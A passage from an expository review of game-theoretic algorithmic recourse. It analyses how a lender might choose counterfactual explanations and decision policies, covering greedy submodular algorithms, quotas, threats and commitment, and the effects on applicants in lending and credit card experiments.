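Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez state the guarantee for total utility, including what the bank earns from people it already accepts. This guarantee can be very weak. If those people provide two-thirds of the best possible utility, a bank that explained nothing would already meet it. The same reasoning also applies to the gain over explaining nothing, so the algorithm secures at least 63% of the extra utility that k explanations could bring. Buchbinder and Feldman (2024), in *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization*, describe this ratio as optimal for monotone submodular functions with a cap on the number of items.

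The algorithm is also fast. Each step tests up to m profiles as possible explanations, and each test checks the effect on up to m starting profiles, so the running time over k steps grows in proportion to km². That comes to about 3.2 million checks for the LendingClub experiment and 1.6 billion for the credit card data, both manageable on a modern computer. Because a profile's contribution never increases as the set grows, the algorithm can also skip any profile whose last calculated contribution is below the best one found in the current step. Buchbinder and Feldman note that this shortcut, called lazy evaluation, has long been known to save time in practice.

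The number of features is a more serious limit. With 100,000 profiles, choosing even 20 explanations could take 200 billion checks. Summarising people's data reduces the number of profiles and may lower accuracy only slightly. Tsirtsis reports that the best model trained on the clustered credit card data was right 80.49% of the time, compared with 80.59% for the best model trained on the original features.

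### More explanations can leave applicants worse off

In the three-group example, p1 alone would bring the bank 0.08, because only r1 would follow it. p2 alone would bring in 0.10 from r1 and r2, and p3 alone would bring in 0.06 from all three groups. The greedy algorithm therefore starts with p2.

Once p2 is in the set, p1 is worth much less. It would still attract r1, but the bank's earnings from each person in that group would rise only from 0.25 to 0.4, which adds 0.03 across the population. p3 would bring in r3 and add 0.02. The algorithm therefore picks p1 second and p3 third.

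| Explanations in the set | Bank's gain | Applicants' surplus | Groups that get the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | r1 |
| p2 (greedy choice for k = 1) | 0.10 | 0.12 | r1, r2 |
| p3 | 0.06 | 0.34 | r1, r2, r3 |
| p1 and p2 (greedy choice for k = 2) | 0.13 | 0.06 | r1, r2 |
| p1 and p3 | 0.12 | 0.22 | r1, r2, r3 |
| p2 and p3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | r1, r2, r3 |
| p1, p2 and p3 (k = 3) | 0.15 | 0.12 | r1, r2, r3 |

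Here the greedy choice is the best one for the bank at every size. The bank's gain rises from 0.10 with one explanation to 0.13 with two and 0.15 with three, by a smaller amount each time. The applicants' surplus falls from 0.12 to 0.06 when the bank adds a second explanation, and returns to 0.12 with the third.

The second explanation doesn't get any more people a loan. It only moves r1 from p2 to p1, which costs each person in that group an extra 0.3. The bank has nothing useful to tell r3, because even the easier of its two targets would cost 1.2, more than the loan's value of 1.

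Raising the cap hurts applicants here, even though it looks like a step towards transparency. Those in r1 keep 0.2 each, which leaves them better off than if the bank had explained nothing, but they would have kept 0.5 if the bank had been allowed only one explanation. Their higher chance of repaying makes up for this loss only if they care much more about avoiding default than about getting the loan.

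A bank that chose its explanations to minimise applicants' effort would avoid this problem, because an extra explanation could never increase the distance to the nearest target. In Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's experiments on synthetic data, people's average effort under these minimum-cost explanations fell as k rose.

With two explanations, the bank could also have paired p3 with either of the other profiles. Its gain would have been 0.12 instead of 0.13, but the applicants' surplus would have been at least three times as high, and r3 would have got the loan. The greedy algorithm chooses neither pair because the bank's utility gives no weight to applicants' surplus. The size of this trade-off depends on the invented numbers, and in another population the bank might have to give up much more.

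### Reserving explanations for each group

A decision maker may want to avoid leaving out a group like r3. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez propose dividing the profiles into separate categories X₁, ..., X_l and setting a quota for each. If the quotas are d₁, ..., d_l and add up to k, a set A is allowed when

$$|A \cap X_z| \le d_z \quad \text{for every category } z$$

Mathematicians call this rule a partition matroid. A matroid is a collection of allowed sets with two properties. Any part of an allowed set is also allowed, and if one allowed set has fewer items than another, some new item from the larger set can always be added to the smaller one to make another allowed set. Quotas have the second property because the larger set must contain more items than the smaller one in at least one category, so the smaller set has room for another item from that category.

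In the three-group example, the bank could put p1 and p2 in one category and p3 in another, and allow one explanation from each. The greedy algorithm would then choose p2 followed by p3. Compared with the unrestricted choice for k = 2, the bank would lose 0.01 and the applicants' surplus would triple to 0.18.

Quotas weaken the algorithm's guarantee from 63% to 50% of the value of the best allowed set, because an early choice can fill a place that a better explanation could have taken. Suppose a bank may use one explanation from each of two categories. The first category contains a and b, and the second only c. Explanations a and c suit the same 100 applicants, b suits a different 100, and every applicant is worth the same to the bank. If the algorithm happens to pick a first, it can't add b, and adding c reaches nobody new. It then serves 100 applicants, when b and c would have served 200.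 Buchbinder and Feldman describe how later researchers restored the 63% guarantee with a slower method that uses random sampling. Their own algorithm uses no randomness, and its guarantee comes as close to 63% as the user likes.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested quotas on the credit card data, using 32 explanations and four age groups. Without quotas, the greedy algorithm favoured customers aged 25 to 59 and left out people over 60 entirely. Although the bank's utility has no term that penalises age, it weights each profile by its share of the population, so an explanation that suits a small group adds little to the total, however much it would help each member.

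They then repeated the experiment with a quota for each age group. For each group, they calculated how much the outcome probability of its rejected members rose on average once people had responded. This improvement was more even across age groups with quotas than without.

The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee still applies in this experiment, not just the 50% one. Nobody can change their age group, so an explanation chosen for one age group has no effect on the others. The problem therefore splits into four separate ones, and the greedy algorithm makes the same choices as if the bank had run it on each age group alone.

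The results are less informative about whether older customers benefited. The measure of improvement is the bank's estimate of how likely people are to pay, which leaves out the effort they spent. In the three-group example, adding p1 would score well on this measure because it would raise r1's outcome probability, even though it would lower r1's surplus. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also don't report how much utility the bank lost by using quotas.

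A quota for an age group also doesn't ensure that everyone in it has a usable explanation. In these data, people can't change their marital status or education either, so an explanation helps only those who match it on all three traits. Each age group contains eight types of customer, given two marital statuses and four education levels. If the bank splits its 32 explanations equally, each age group gets eight, but the algorithm may choose several for one profitable type and none for another. The bank could instead reserve one explanation for each of the 32 types, though some people might still find theirs too hard to act on.

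## Choosing the decision policy and the explanations together

A bank with a fixed policy can only choose what to tell the people it rejects. If it can also choose whom to reject, it can earn more by turning away some applicants it would have profited from accepting, because in this model people who are sure of a loan have no reason to become safer borrowers. The extra earnings come from applicants who would otherwise have qualified, and depend on the bank threatening to reject them unless they become safer borrowers, even though it would lose money by carrying out the threat.

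### The best policy for a given set of explanations

The decision maker now chooses both π and A to maximise u(π, A). As before, A can contain at most k profiles, and π must accept all of them. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that this problem is also NP-hard, but that the best policy is easy to compute once A is fixed.

It is easy because the policy is secret. Nobody tries to reach a profile outside A, so the bank's decision about that profile affects only the people who start there. The bank can therefore consider each profile separately. It rejects people whose outcome probability is below γ. It also rejects profitable applicants if A contains a better profile that they can reach at a cost of at most 1, because they will then move and the bank will earn more. It accepts the remaining profitable applicants as they are:

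$$\pi_A^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in A \\ 1 & \text{if } P(y=1 \mid x) \ge \gamma \text{ and no } x' \in A \text{ has } P(y=1 \mid x') > P(y=1 \mid x) \text{ and } c(x, x') \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If people never changed their features, the bank would do best with a threshold rule that accepts everyone with an outcome probability of at least γ. The new policy is stricter, and it depends on what people can change as well as on how likely they are to repay. It can therefore reject a safer applicant while accepting a riskier one. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the bank's only explanation is a profile with an outcome probability of 0.9. The bank will accept an applicant at 0.6 who can't reach that profile but reject one at 0.8 who can, so the safer applicant has to change their features to get the loan.

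### An example with three profiles

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez give a small example with a break-even level γ of 0.1, which makes all three profiles profitable.

| Profile | Share of population | Outcome probability | Cost of reaching the top profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bottom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the bank accepts everyone, it earns 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.44. If it uses the top profile as its only explanation, it should reject the other two groups according to the formula. Both groups then move to the top profile, and the bank earns 0.90. If it adds the middle profile to A, it has to accept the middle group as it is. Only the bottom group then moves to the top profile, and the bank earns 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

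The paper reports the bank's 0.90 and 0.50 but not the applicants' payoffs. The last column below shows each group's payoff, its chance of acceptance minus its cost, calculated separately from the same numbers.

| Explanations in A | Who moves | Bank's utility | Applicants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Top | Middle and bottom, to the top | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Top and middle | Bottom, to the top | 0.50 | 0.96 |

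The bank's best plan doubles its utility and leaves most applicants worse off. Each person in the middle group gives up 0.3 in utility to get a loan that the threshold rule would have given them without any change, and each person in the bottom group gives up 0.4. They are willing to make the change only because the policy the bank has chosen would otherwise reject them. With a fixed policy, following the bank's advice could never leave people worse off than if the bank had explained nothing.

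Applicants may also gain from the better outcome. Moving to the top raises the middle group's probability of a good outcome by 0.5, so the change is worthwhile if a good outcome is worth at least 0.6 more to them than a bad one. But people who valued a good outcome that much would make the change even with the loan guaranteed, provided the bank told them about it. The threat of rejection therefore helps only those who undervalue good outcomes or wouldn't otherwise act on them, and advice would be enough for everyone else.

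The second explanation helps applicants here because it is also a guarantee. Once the bank names the middle profile, it can no longer reject the 80% of people who already have it.

### Who provides the extra utility

In general, as in this example, a bank that maximises its utility never uses an explanation with an outcome probability below γ, so the threshold rule already accepts every profile the bank might recommend. Choosing the policy as well therefore gives people below γ no new targets. With the best set of explanations for the threshold policy, the bank already earns as much from those people as it can with k explanations. Any further gain must come from people above γ whom the threshold policy would accept but the new policy rejects.

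Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez found that the advantage of choosing the policy and explanations together grew as it became easier for people to change their features. The advantage was clearer in the credit card data, where customers can't erase a history of overdue payments. Most of those customers did not improve their outcome probability when the bank chose only the explanations, but a large portion did when it also chose the policy. The threshold rule accepted half of the customers in these data, so it would probably have accepted many of those who improved under the joint policy even if they had changed nothing. Their improvement may be real, but it isn't evidence that the joint policy gave more people access to credit.

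### Why an extra explanation can cost the bank money

The bank's utility when it uses the set A and the best policy for A is h(A). Adding a profile to A attracts people from other profiles, but this benefit shrinks as A grows because more of those people already have good targets. It also obliges the bank to accept everyone who starts at the new profile, including some who might otherwise have moved to a better one. This loss grows with A because a larger set may contain a better target for them.

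Because of both effects, an explanation adds less utility when it joins a larger set, so h is submodular. However, h isn't monotone, because the loss from adding an explanation can exceed the benefit. In the example, adding the middle profile to an empty set raises the bank's utility from 0.44 to 0.45, because the bottom group can move there at a cost of 0.5. Adding it to a set that already contains the top profile lowers the bank's utility from 0.90 to 0.50.

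Whatever set A the bank chooses, the formula ensures that the bank earns at least as much from each group as it would under the threshold rule, so h(A) never falls below 0.44, the amount the bank would earn by explaining nothing.

### Random Greedy

The ordinary greedy algorithm has no constant-factor guarantee for submodular functions that aren't monotone. Suppose you can choose up to 100 items. One item is worth 2 but makes all the others worthless, and each of 100 other items is worth 1. The greedy algorithm picks the item worth 2 first and ends with a total of 2, while choosing the other 100 items would give 100.

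Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues solved this problem in *Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* by adding randomness. In each of k rounds, their Random Greedy algorithm finds the k items that would add the most to the current set and picks one of them with equal probability. The list includes dummy items of no value, so the algorithm can add nothing in a round. In the abstract example, it has about a 2% chance of picking the harmful item and ends with about 62 on average.

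In the three-profile example with k = 2, the best first choices are the top profile, which adds 0.46, and the middle profile, which adds 0.01. The algorithm is equally likely to pick either. After the top profile, both remaining profiles would lower utility, so it picks a dummy and finishes with 0.90. After the middle profile, it finishes with 0.50 if it picks the top profile and 0.45 if it picks a dummy. Its average is 0.69, or 76% of the best possible. The ordinary greedy algorithm would have found the best set here if it had stopped when no addition helped, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general.

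The proof starts from the fact that any given item has at most a 1/k chance of selection in each round. After i rounds, it is still outside the set with probability at least (1 − 1/k)^i. Buchbinder and colleagues show that if you add the algorithm's choices so far to the best set A*, the combined set keeps on average at least that fraction of the value of A*. As with ordinary greedy selection, each round then gains on average at least 1/k of the difference between the combined set's value and the current set's value. Over k rounds, this gives

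$$\mathbb{E}[h(A)] \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{k-1} h(A^*) \ge \frac{1}{e}\, h(A^*) \approx 0.37\, h(A^*)$$

This guarantee is weak for a bank. In the example, 37% of 0.90 is 0.33, which is less than the 0.44 the bank earns by explaining nothing. More generally, the 1/e guarantee is useful only if the best plan would earn more than about 2.7 times as much as the threshold rule alone.

The guarantee is stronger for functions that are close to monotone. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) measures this closeness by m, the smallest fraction of a set's value that can remain after items are added to it. Random Greedy achieves at least m(1 − 1/e) + (1 − m)/e of the best value. In the three-profile example, the worst drop is from 0.90 to 0.44, so m is about 0.49 and the guarantee rises to about 50%.

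Researchers have since improved on the 1/e guarantee for non-monotone functions in general. *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the guarantee rose through 0.372 and 0.385 to 0.401, and shows how to reach 0.401 without randomness. *A (2√3-3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (Aggarwal and Du, 2026) raises it to about 0.464, close to the proven upper limit of about 0.470 for methods that evaluate the function a manageable number of times. Both results cover matroid constraints, so a bank could also use these methods with quotas for different age groups.

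Random Greedy is still attractive because it is simple and its running time grows no faster than that of ordinary greedy selection with a fixed policy. The bank can also run it repeatedly and keep the best result. In the three-profile example, each run has a 50% chance of finding the best set, so the chance that ten runs all miss it is less than one in a thousand.

### Promises and threats

Suppose the bank has told the middle group that the top profile would qualify, and one applicant returns without having changed anything. The bank would rather accept this person, because it earns 0.4 on average by accepting and nothing by rejecting. If applicants expect this, nobody in the middle or bottom group will make the change, and the bank will earn 0.44 instead of 0.90.

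The joint policy therefore requires the bank to commit to it in advance. Otherwise, once people have responded, the bank will accept anyone above γ, which is the threshold rule. It can still use explanations to encourage people below γ to improve, because it is in the bank's interest to reject those who don't.

Tsirtsis describes the bank as committing to grant the loan once the applicant has made the recommended changes. This promise is easier to keep than the threat, since the bank profits from accepting a person who has reached a profile in A. But the bank might be tempted to ask for more. In the earlier three-group example, r2 spends 0.9 to reach p2. If going on to p1 costs another 0.4, the bank could refuse the loan at p2 and recommend p1, raising its payoff from 0.25 to 0.4. The applicant would agree, because the 0.9 is already spent and the loan is worth 1, but would end up 0.3 worse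 off than if they had ignored the bank. The requirement that π accept every profile in A rules this out. Commitment to the promise therefore protects applicants, unlike commitment to the threat, which makes them bear costs for loans they could have had without changing anything.

A bank might make its threat credible by automating decisions and not letting staff override them. It could also use a milder threat, accepting the middle group's current profile 70% of the time. The group would still move, since moving would raise their chance of a loan by 30 percentage points, which just covers the cost of 0.3. The bank's utility would be the same, and it would lose less on anyone who failed to move. However, applicants would have to know those odds.

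Competition is harder to deal with because the game has only one decision maker. A profitable applicant could take an unchanged application to another lender. If that lender accepts, the applicant avoids the effort of changing anything, and the first bank loses the 0.4 it would have earned. The joint policy is therefore more plausible for a public agency or a dominant lender than for one bank among many.

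Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, find a similar value in commitment when people manipulate their data. In their model, data become less informative as decisions depend on them more strongly, so the decision maker can make more accurate decisions by committing to use the data less. The bank in the recourse game also gains by ignoring information, in its case that an applicant who changes nothing is still profitable.

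### When the bank publishes its policy

*Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues, 2019) studies a version of the game in which the decision maker publishes its entire policy and gives no individual advice, so it can influence people only through the policy. Each person sees the chance of acceptance π(x′) at every profile x′ and chooses the profile with the highest π(x′) − c(x, x′).

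Once the bank publishes its policy, it can no longer find the best one by considering each profile separately, because changing the acceptance probability at one profile can attract people from any other. Tsirtsis and colleagues proved that finding the best published policy is NP-hard, and that the best policy may have to accept some profiles only part of the time.

Their example again has three profiles and a γ of 0.1, but the other numbers differ. The top, middle and bottom profiles make up 10%, 40% and 50% of the population, and their outcome probabilities are 1, 0.7 and 0.4. Moving up one step costs 0.3, moving from the bottom straight to the top costs 1.2, and moving down is free. The best published policy always accepts the top profile, accepts the middle one 70% of the time and never accepts the bottom one.

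| Published policy (top, middle, bottom) | Bank's utility | Applicants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (accept everyone) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0 (best policy without chance) | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 1, 0.7, 0 (best policy overall) | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Accepting the middle profile with a 70% chance lets the bank influence two groups at once. The chance is low enough that people in the middle move to the top, but high enough that people at the bottom, for whom the top is too hard to reach, move to the middle. People in the middle would stay there if the bank always accepted that profile, and people at the bottom would have no reason to move if it never did.

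The lottery raises the bank's utility by only 0.03 and cuts the applicants' average payoff by 0.27. Under the lottery, 30% of the people who move from the bottom to the middle put in the effort and still don't get the loan. Counterfactual explanations prevent this because they guarantee acceptance. In this population, that guarantee limits a bank with a secret policy to a utility of 0.63, so the bank would get more utility by publishing the lottery.

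The bank also has to commit to following the policy it publishes. Under the lottery, it turns away people at the middle profile even though each would earn it 0.6 on average. Publication makes a fixed cutoff easier to enforce, since an applicant who meets the criteria can object to a rejection. Publication helps less with a lottery, because no single applicant can tell whether the bank used a 70% chance.

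Tsirtsis and colleagues show that at least one optimal policy looks like a staircase when the cost of moving up grows with distance, moving down is free, and the cost of a move is the sum of the costs of its steps. Each profitable profile has either the same acceptance probability as the next better one, or a probability lower by exactly the cost of moving up, with a minimum of zero. People facing such a drop gain nothing on balance by moving, but the model assumes that they move anyway. A bank using this policy would probably want larger drops, because a slight underestimate of the cost would otherwise leave people where they are.

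For other costs, they use an algorithm that adjusts one profile's acceptance probability at a time until no single adjustment helps, so it may miss the best policy. On the credit card data, it increased the share of customers who received a favourable decision from 50%, under the threshold rule with no strategic response, to between 52% and 66%, depending on how easily people could change. A policy designed to make people improve can therefore extend credit to more of them, but these percentages don't include the cost of the changes they made.

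## How game-based recourse compares with minimum-cost recourse

A bank that can use only k explanations could choose them for profit, to keep applicants' effort low, or to reach as many applicants as it can. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez compared these approaches on lending and credit card data, and their own methods, which choose for profit, earned the decision maker the most. That ranking was close to inevitable because they scored every method by the decision maker's utility. In their synthetic data, people also put in more effort under these methods.

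### Three objectives

For a single applicant, minimum-cost recourse names the accepted profile that is easiest to reach. Under a cap, applicants have to share k targets, so the bank looks for the set that keeps their total cost lowest:

$$A_{\text{cost}} = \arg\min_{A \subseteq \mathcal{P}_\pi,\; |A| \le k} \; \sum_{x_i \text{ rejected}} P(x_i) \min_{x \in A} c(x_i, x)$$

Mathematicians call this a k-median problem. It is like placing k depots to minimize the total distance customers travel when each uses the nearest one.

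The k-median rule minimizes a sum of costs that includes people who would never act on the explanation. Suppose two groups of rejected applicants are equally large and the bank can use only one explanation, either a or b. Reaching a would cost the first group 0.5 and the second group 3, while reaching b would cost them 1.1 and 1.5. The k-median rule picks b because its costs add up to 2.6 instead of 3.5. But reaching b costs both groups more than the loan is worth, so nobody acts on it, whereas the first group would have acted on a and got the loan.

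A bank can avoid this by maximising coverage, which is the share of people with at least one explanation worth following:

$$A_{\text{cover}} = \arg\max_{A \subseteq \mathcal{P}_\pi,\; |A| \le k} \; \sum_{x_i \text{ rejected}} P(x_i)\, \mathbb{1}[R(x_i) \cap A \neq \emptyset]$$

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez call this the diverse method and use it to represent earlier work on diverse explanations. But in most of the work Karimi and colleagues survey, diversity means giving one person several different options, often because nobody knows which changes that person would prefer. The coverage method gives each person one option, so it tests how many people the explanations reach, not whether having a choice helps them.

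The game weights each person who moves by what the bank earns from them:

$$A_{\text{utility}} = \arg\max_{A \subseteq \mathcal{P}_\pi,\; |A| \le k} \; \sum_{x_i \text{ rejected}} P(x_i) \max_{x \in A \cap R(x_i)} \big(P(y=1 \mid x) - \gamma\big)$$

A person with no explanation worth following adds 0 to the bank's utility. If every accepted profile has the same outcome probability q, and q is above γ, the bank gains q − γ from each person who moves. Its total gain is then (q − γ) times the coverage, so maximising utility and maximising coverage give the same set of explanations.

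The two objectives stay close if outcome probabilities vary little compared with the bank's margin. Suppose they range from q_min to q_max. The coverage set reaches at least as many people as the bank's best set and earns at least q_min − γ from each, so it secures at least this fraction of the best possible gain:

$$\frac{q_{\min} - \gamma}{q_{\max} - \gamma}$$

For accepted profiles between 0.90 and 0.95, the fraction is 67% if γ is 0.80 but 17% if γ is 0.89. The choice of objective therefore matters most to a lender that accepts some barely profitable borrowers.

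In the three-group example, with γ at 0.5 and accepted profiles from 0.6 to 0.9, the guarantee is only 25%. The next table shows each profile's score when it is the bank's only explanation.

| Only explanation | Total cost, weighted by population share | Share of population that moves | Bank's gain | Applicants' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.74 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| p2 | 0.52 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
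| p3 | 0.26 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The minimum-cost and coverage objectives both lead to p3, while the game leads to p2. Compared with p3, p2 earns the bank an extra 0.04 and lowers applicants' surplus by 0.22. All three groups are worse off, because applicants in r1 and r2 have to do more for the same loan and those in r3 no longer get one.

The methods also differ in how they assign explanations from a fixed set. If A contains all three profiles, a bank gains 0.06 by naming each applicant's easiest target and 0.15 by naming the safest target each applicant will accept.

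### The lending and credit card experiments

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez used two public datasets.

| | LendingClub | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,266,817 loans, 2007–2018 | 30,000 card holders |
| Good outcome | Borrower repays in full | Customer does not default next month |
| Profiles | 400 | 3,200 |
| Break-even level γ | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Features people cannot change | None | Marital status, age group, education |

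The experiments compared five methods. The first, called the black box, accepts everyone with an outcome probability of at least γ and gives no explanations. Three others keep that policy and add explanations, chosen by minimum cost, by coverage, or by the greedy algorithm for the decision maker's utility. The fifth chooses the policy and the explanations together.

The cost of a change is α times the largest percentile shift it requires in any feature, measured as a fraction of the population. Impossible changes, such as erasing a record of overdue payments, have an infinite cost. Since acceptance is worth 1, a rejected applicant will shift features by up to 1/α to be accepted. With α at 2, for example, someone at the 20th percentile of income would raise their income to the 70th percentile to get a loan.

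Both game-based methods beat the other three on both datasets at every value of α tested. The joint method's lead grew as α fell and change became easier, and the extreme case shows why. At the lowest allowed value, α = 1, no change in the LendingClub data costs more than the loan is worth. A lender could then name the safest profile and accept only people who match it, and the whole population would change to match. At higher values of α, fewer people can reach that profile.

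On the LendingClub data, the game-based methods needed only a few explanations to do significantly better than the others. This fits the diminishing returns of a submodular objective.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez set γ at the median estimated outcome probability, so that the threshold policy would accept half the population. They didn't take it from a lender's accounts. In the LendingClub data γ is 0.97, so a lender gains at most 0.03 per loan even if every borrower repays. A method can therefore have a large relative lead while adding very little per loan.

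The LendingClub records also cover only loans that the company made, so the people the experiment treats as rejected are approved borrowers with below-median estimates. Researchers know whether these borrowers repaid, but people LendingClub turned down may differ from them in ways the five features don't capture.

### What applicants paid

The synthetic experiments are the only ones in which Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez plot people's average costs, which were highest under the joint method.

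The game-based methods required more effort largely because of how the data was generated. For each pair of profiles, the cost of moving was equally likely to be a random number between 0 and 1 or a prohibitive 2. Outcome probabilities were drawn separately, also between 0 and 1, and γ was 0.3.

With 20 explanations, about 10 of the suggested changes cost a typical person less than the loan is worth. The lowest of 10 random costs averages about 0.09 of the loan's value. Harder changes are no safer on average in these data, so the safest of the 10 costs about 0.5 on average. A person who makes the change therefore keeps about 0.9 of the loan's value under minimum-cost explanations and about 0.5 under the game.

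In real data, a better profile may well take more effort to reach. The next table lists the main changes that each method recommended for the student card holder described earlier.

| | Starting profile | Minimum-cost target | Game's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment probability | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Most recent bill | $2,145 | $2,003 | $1,750 |
| Highest bill in six months | $2,246 | $2,084 | $1,929 |
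| Months of high spending, out of six | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest payment in six months | $191 | $188 | $221 |
| Most recent payment | $123 | $124 | $100 |

The game's target includes a lower recent payment, which is odd advice for someone trying to become a safer borrower. Each target represents a cluster of customers, so it probably describes traits that safer customers tend to have, not what made them safer.

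The student was 0.01 below the bank's threshold, yet even the minimum-cost explanation took her 0.02 above it. The bank was limited to 160 explanations for 3,200 profiles, so the accepted profile closest to her may not have been among them. Without that limit, minimum-cost recourse could have required a smaller change. The baseline in these experiments is therefore less favourable to applicants than ordinary minimum-cost recourse.

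She would have followed either explanation, so her example can't show how many people have a usable explanation under one method but not the other. In the three-group example, r3 did worse in this respect.

### A comparison on the decision maker's terms

If the bank could find the best set of explanations exactly, no other explanations could earn it more under the same policy, whatever the data. The greedy algorithm only approximates that set, so another method could do better, but it is unsurprising that the greedy algorithm ranks first. Minimum-cost explanations would have a similar advantage if the methods were compared by the effort they require. The experiments are useful for showing how much the bank gains, which depends on γ, α and the estimated outcome probabilities.

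The utility score also leaves out any loss to applicants. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023) shows in a related model that recourse can harm applicants when the decision maker offers it to serve its own interests.

Estimation errors also favour the game-based methods, because these methods look for profiles with high estimated outcome probabilities and the utility score uses the same estimates. Suppose several profiles in the LendingClub data have a true repayment probability of 0.98, but their estimates range from 0.97 to 0.99. The game picks the profile estimated at 0.99, so its estimated margin is 0.02, although the true margin is 0.01. Minimum-cost explanations are less affected because, among accepted profiles, they don't favour those with high estimates. Scoring the chosen explanations with estimates from separate data would reduce the problem.

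The experiments also don't test a simple alternative. A bank could limit its explanations to profiles well above γ, then name the one that is easiest for each applicant to reach. In the three-group example, requiring profiles with an outcome probability of at least 0.75 would send r1 and r2 to p2 and earn the bank 0.10. That is more than the 0.06 from ordinary minimum-cost explanations, but less than the 0.15 from the game with all three profiles.

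This alternative should do much better than ordinary minimum-cost explanations in the synthetic data. With 200 profiles, the 20 safest have an average outcome probability of about 0.95. If the bank names whichever of these is easiest for each person to reach, it earns about 0.65 from each person who moves, and the change takes them about 0.09 in effort. If it names the safest one within their reach, it earns about 0.69, and the change takes about 0.5 in effort. Ordinary minimum-cost explanations would earn it about 0.35. In these data, therefore, most of the bank's advantage comes from limiting its explanations to safe profiles, and most of the applicants' extra effort comes from being assigned the safest profile they can reach instead of the easiest.

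### Costs and responses

Minimum-cost recourse only requires ranking each person's possible changes correctly by cost. If every change became twice as hard, each person's easiest target would stay the same. Game-based recourse also requires estimating whether a change costs a person more than the loan is worth to them, and a mistake in that estimate can lead the bank to give advice that nobody follows.

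This makes some new ways of estimating costs less useful for the game. *Follow the Herd* (2026) infers costs from data on how people actually change, on the assumption that common changes are easy:

$$c(x, x') \propto -\log p(x' \mid x)$$

Here p(x'|x) is the probability that a person with profile x next has profile x'. If 10% of people make one change and 1% make another, the formula assigns the rarer change twice the cost. This ranks the changes, but the formula gives costs only up to an unknown multiple, so a bank can't tell whether an applicant would find either change worth making to get a loan. It could estimate the multiple from how often applicants decline its advice. A change may also be rare because few people want to make it, even if it is easy.

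*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that most existing methods assume full knowledge of the cost function. Its method instead asks each person a series of questions to narrow down their costs before recommending a change. In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write that nobody had seriously benchmarked the popular cost functions, either computationally or with people.

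The percentile measure of cost in the 2020 experiments probably understates how hard it is to reach ambitious targets. Karimi and colleagues give the example that raising school grades from the 50th to the 55th percentile is easier than raising them from the 90th to the 95th, but a plain percentile shift treats the two as equal. The measure also counts only the largest shift, so any other changes the student makes add nothing to the cost if they are no larger. The game's targets tend to require more change, so both simplifications are likely to favour the game.

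People may not respond to costs the way either method assumes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, studied how 362 participants reacted to recommendations of varying difficulty. Acceptance did not correlate with the distance between a person's current state and the recommended one. Participants were most willing to act on the nearest recommendation and about equally willing to act on the others.

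Recommending the nearest target, as minimum-cost recourse does, has an advantage if people are most likely to act on it. But if they are equally willing to act on all the other targets, a bank that doesn't recommend the nearest one might as well recommend the safest. In the three-group example, the bank earns 0.1 from each member of r1 who moves to p3 and 0.4 from each who moves to p1, so it would do better to recommend p1 as long as people were more than a quarter as likely to act on it as on a recommendation of p3.

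*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) studies a related problem. It estimates how hard it is for people to manipulate different behaviours and builds decision rules that account for this. In a large field experiment in Kenya, these rules outperformed ones from standard machine learning. The result supports planning for people's responses, but it doesn't show that people will make a harder change when an easier one would have been enough.

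### When applicants share explanations

Under minimum-cost explanations, applicants gain nothing by sharing their explanations with each other, because each already has the easiest target in the set and every target guarantees acceptance. Under game-based explanations, some applicants would find an easier target this way, so sharing reduces the bank's advantage.

In the LendingClub leakage test described earlier, the joint method kept a significant advantage even when people were likely to see a second explanation. But if there were 20 explanations, the chance that the leaked one was the easiest for that person would have been only about 5%. A leaked explanation could also have been easier than the person's own without being the easiest of all, so more than 5% may have switched.

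If every explanation leaked, all applicants could choose from the whole set, and a bank using all three profiles in the three-group example would gain no more than with minimum-cost explanations. A bank that expected the leak could use p2 alone and still gain 0.10. Full leakage would therefore stop the bank from setting different targets for applicants with the same options, but the bank could still choose how demanding the easiest target is.

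Leaking accepted profiles does more damage if applicants can lie. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models applicants who can copy a profile they know the system accepts without changing their actual features. In simulations on three datasets, giving recourse to more people generally led more of them to misreport their features and fewer to make the recommended change. Minimum-cost explanations don't prevent this, since a target near the decision boundary is often the easiest to imitate.

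Chen and colleagues also use the decision maker's payoff to choose explanations, but unlike the 2020 game, they use it only to decide which rejected applicants receive advice. Their system first finds each applicant's minimum-cost recourse, then releases the subset that maximises its true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

### Later comparisons

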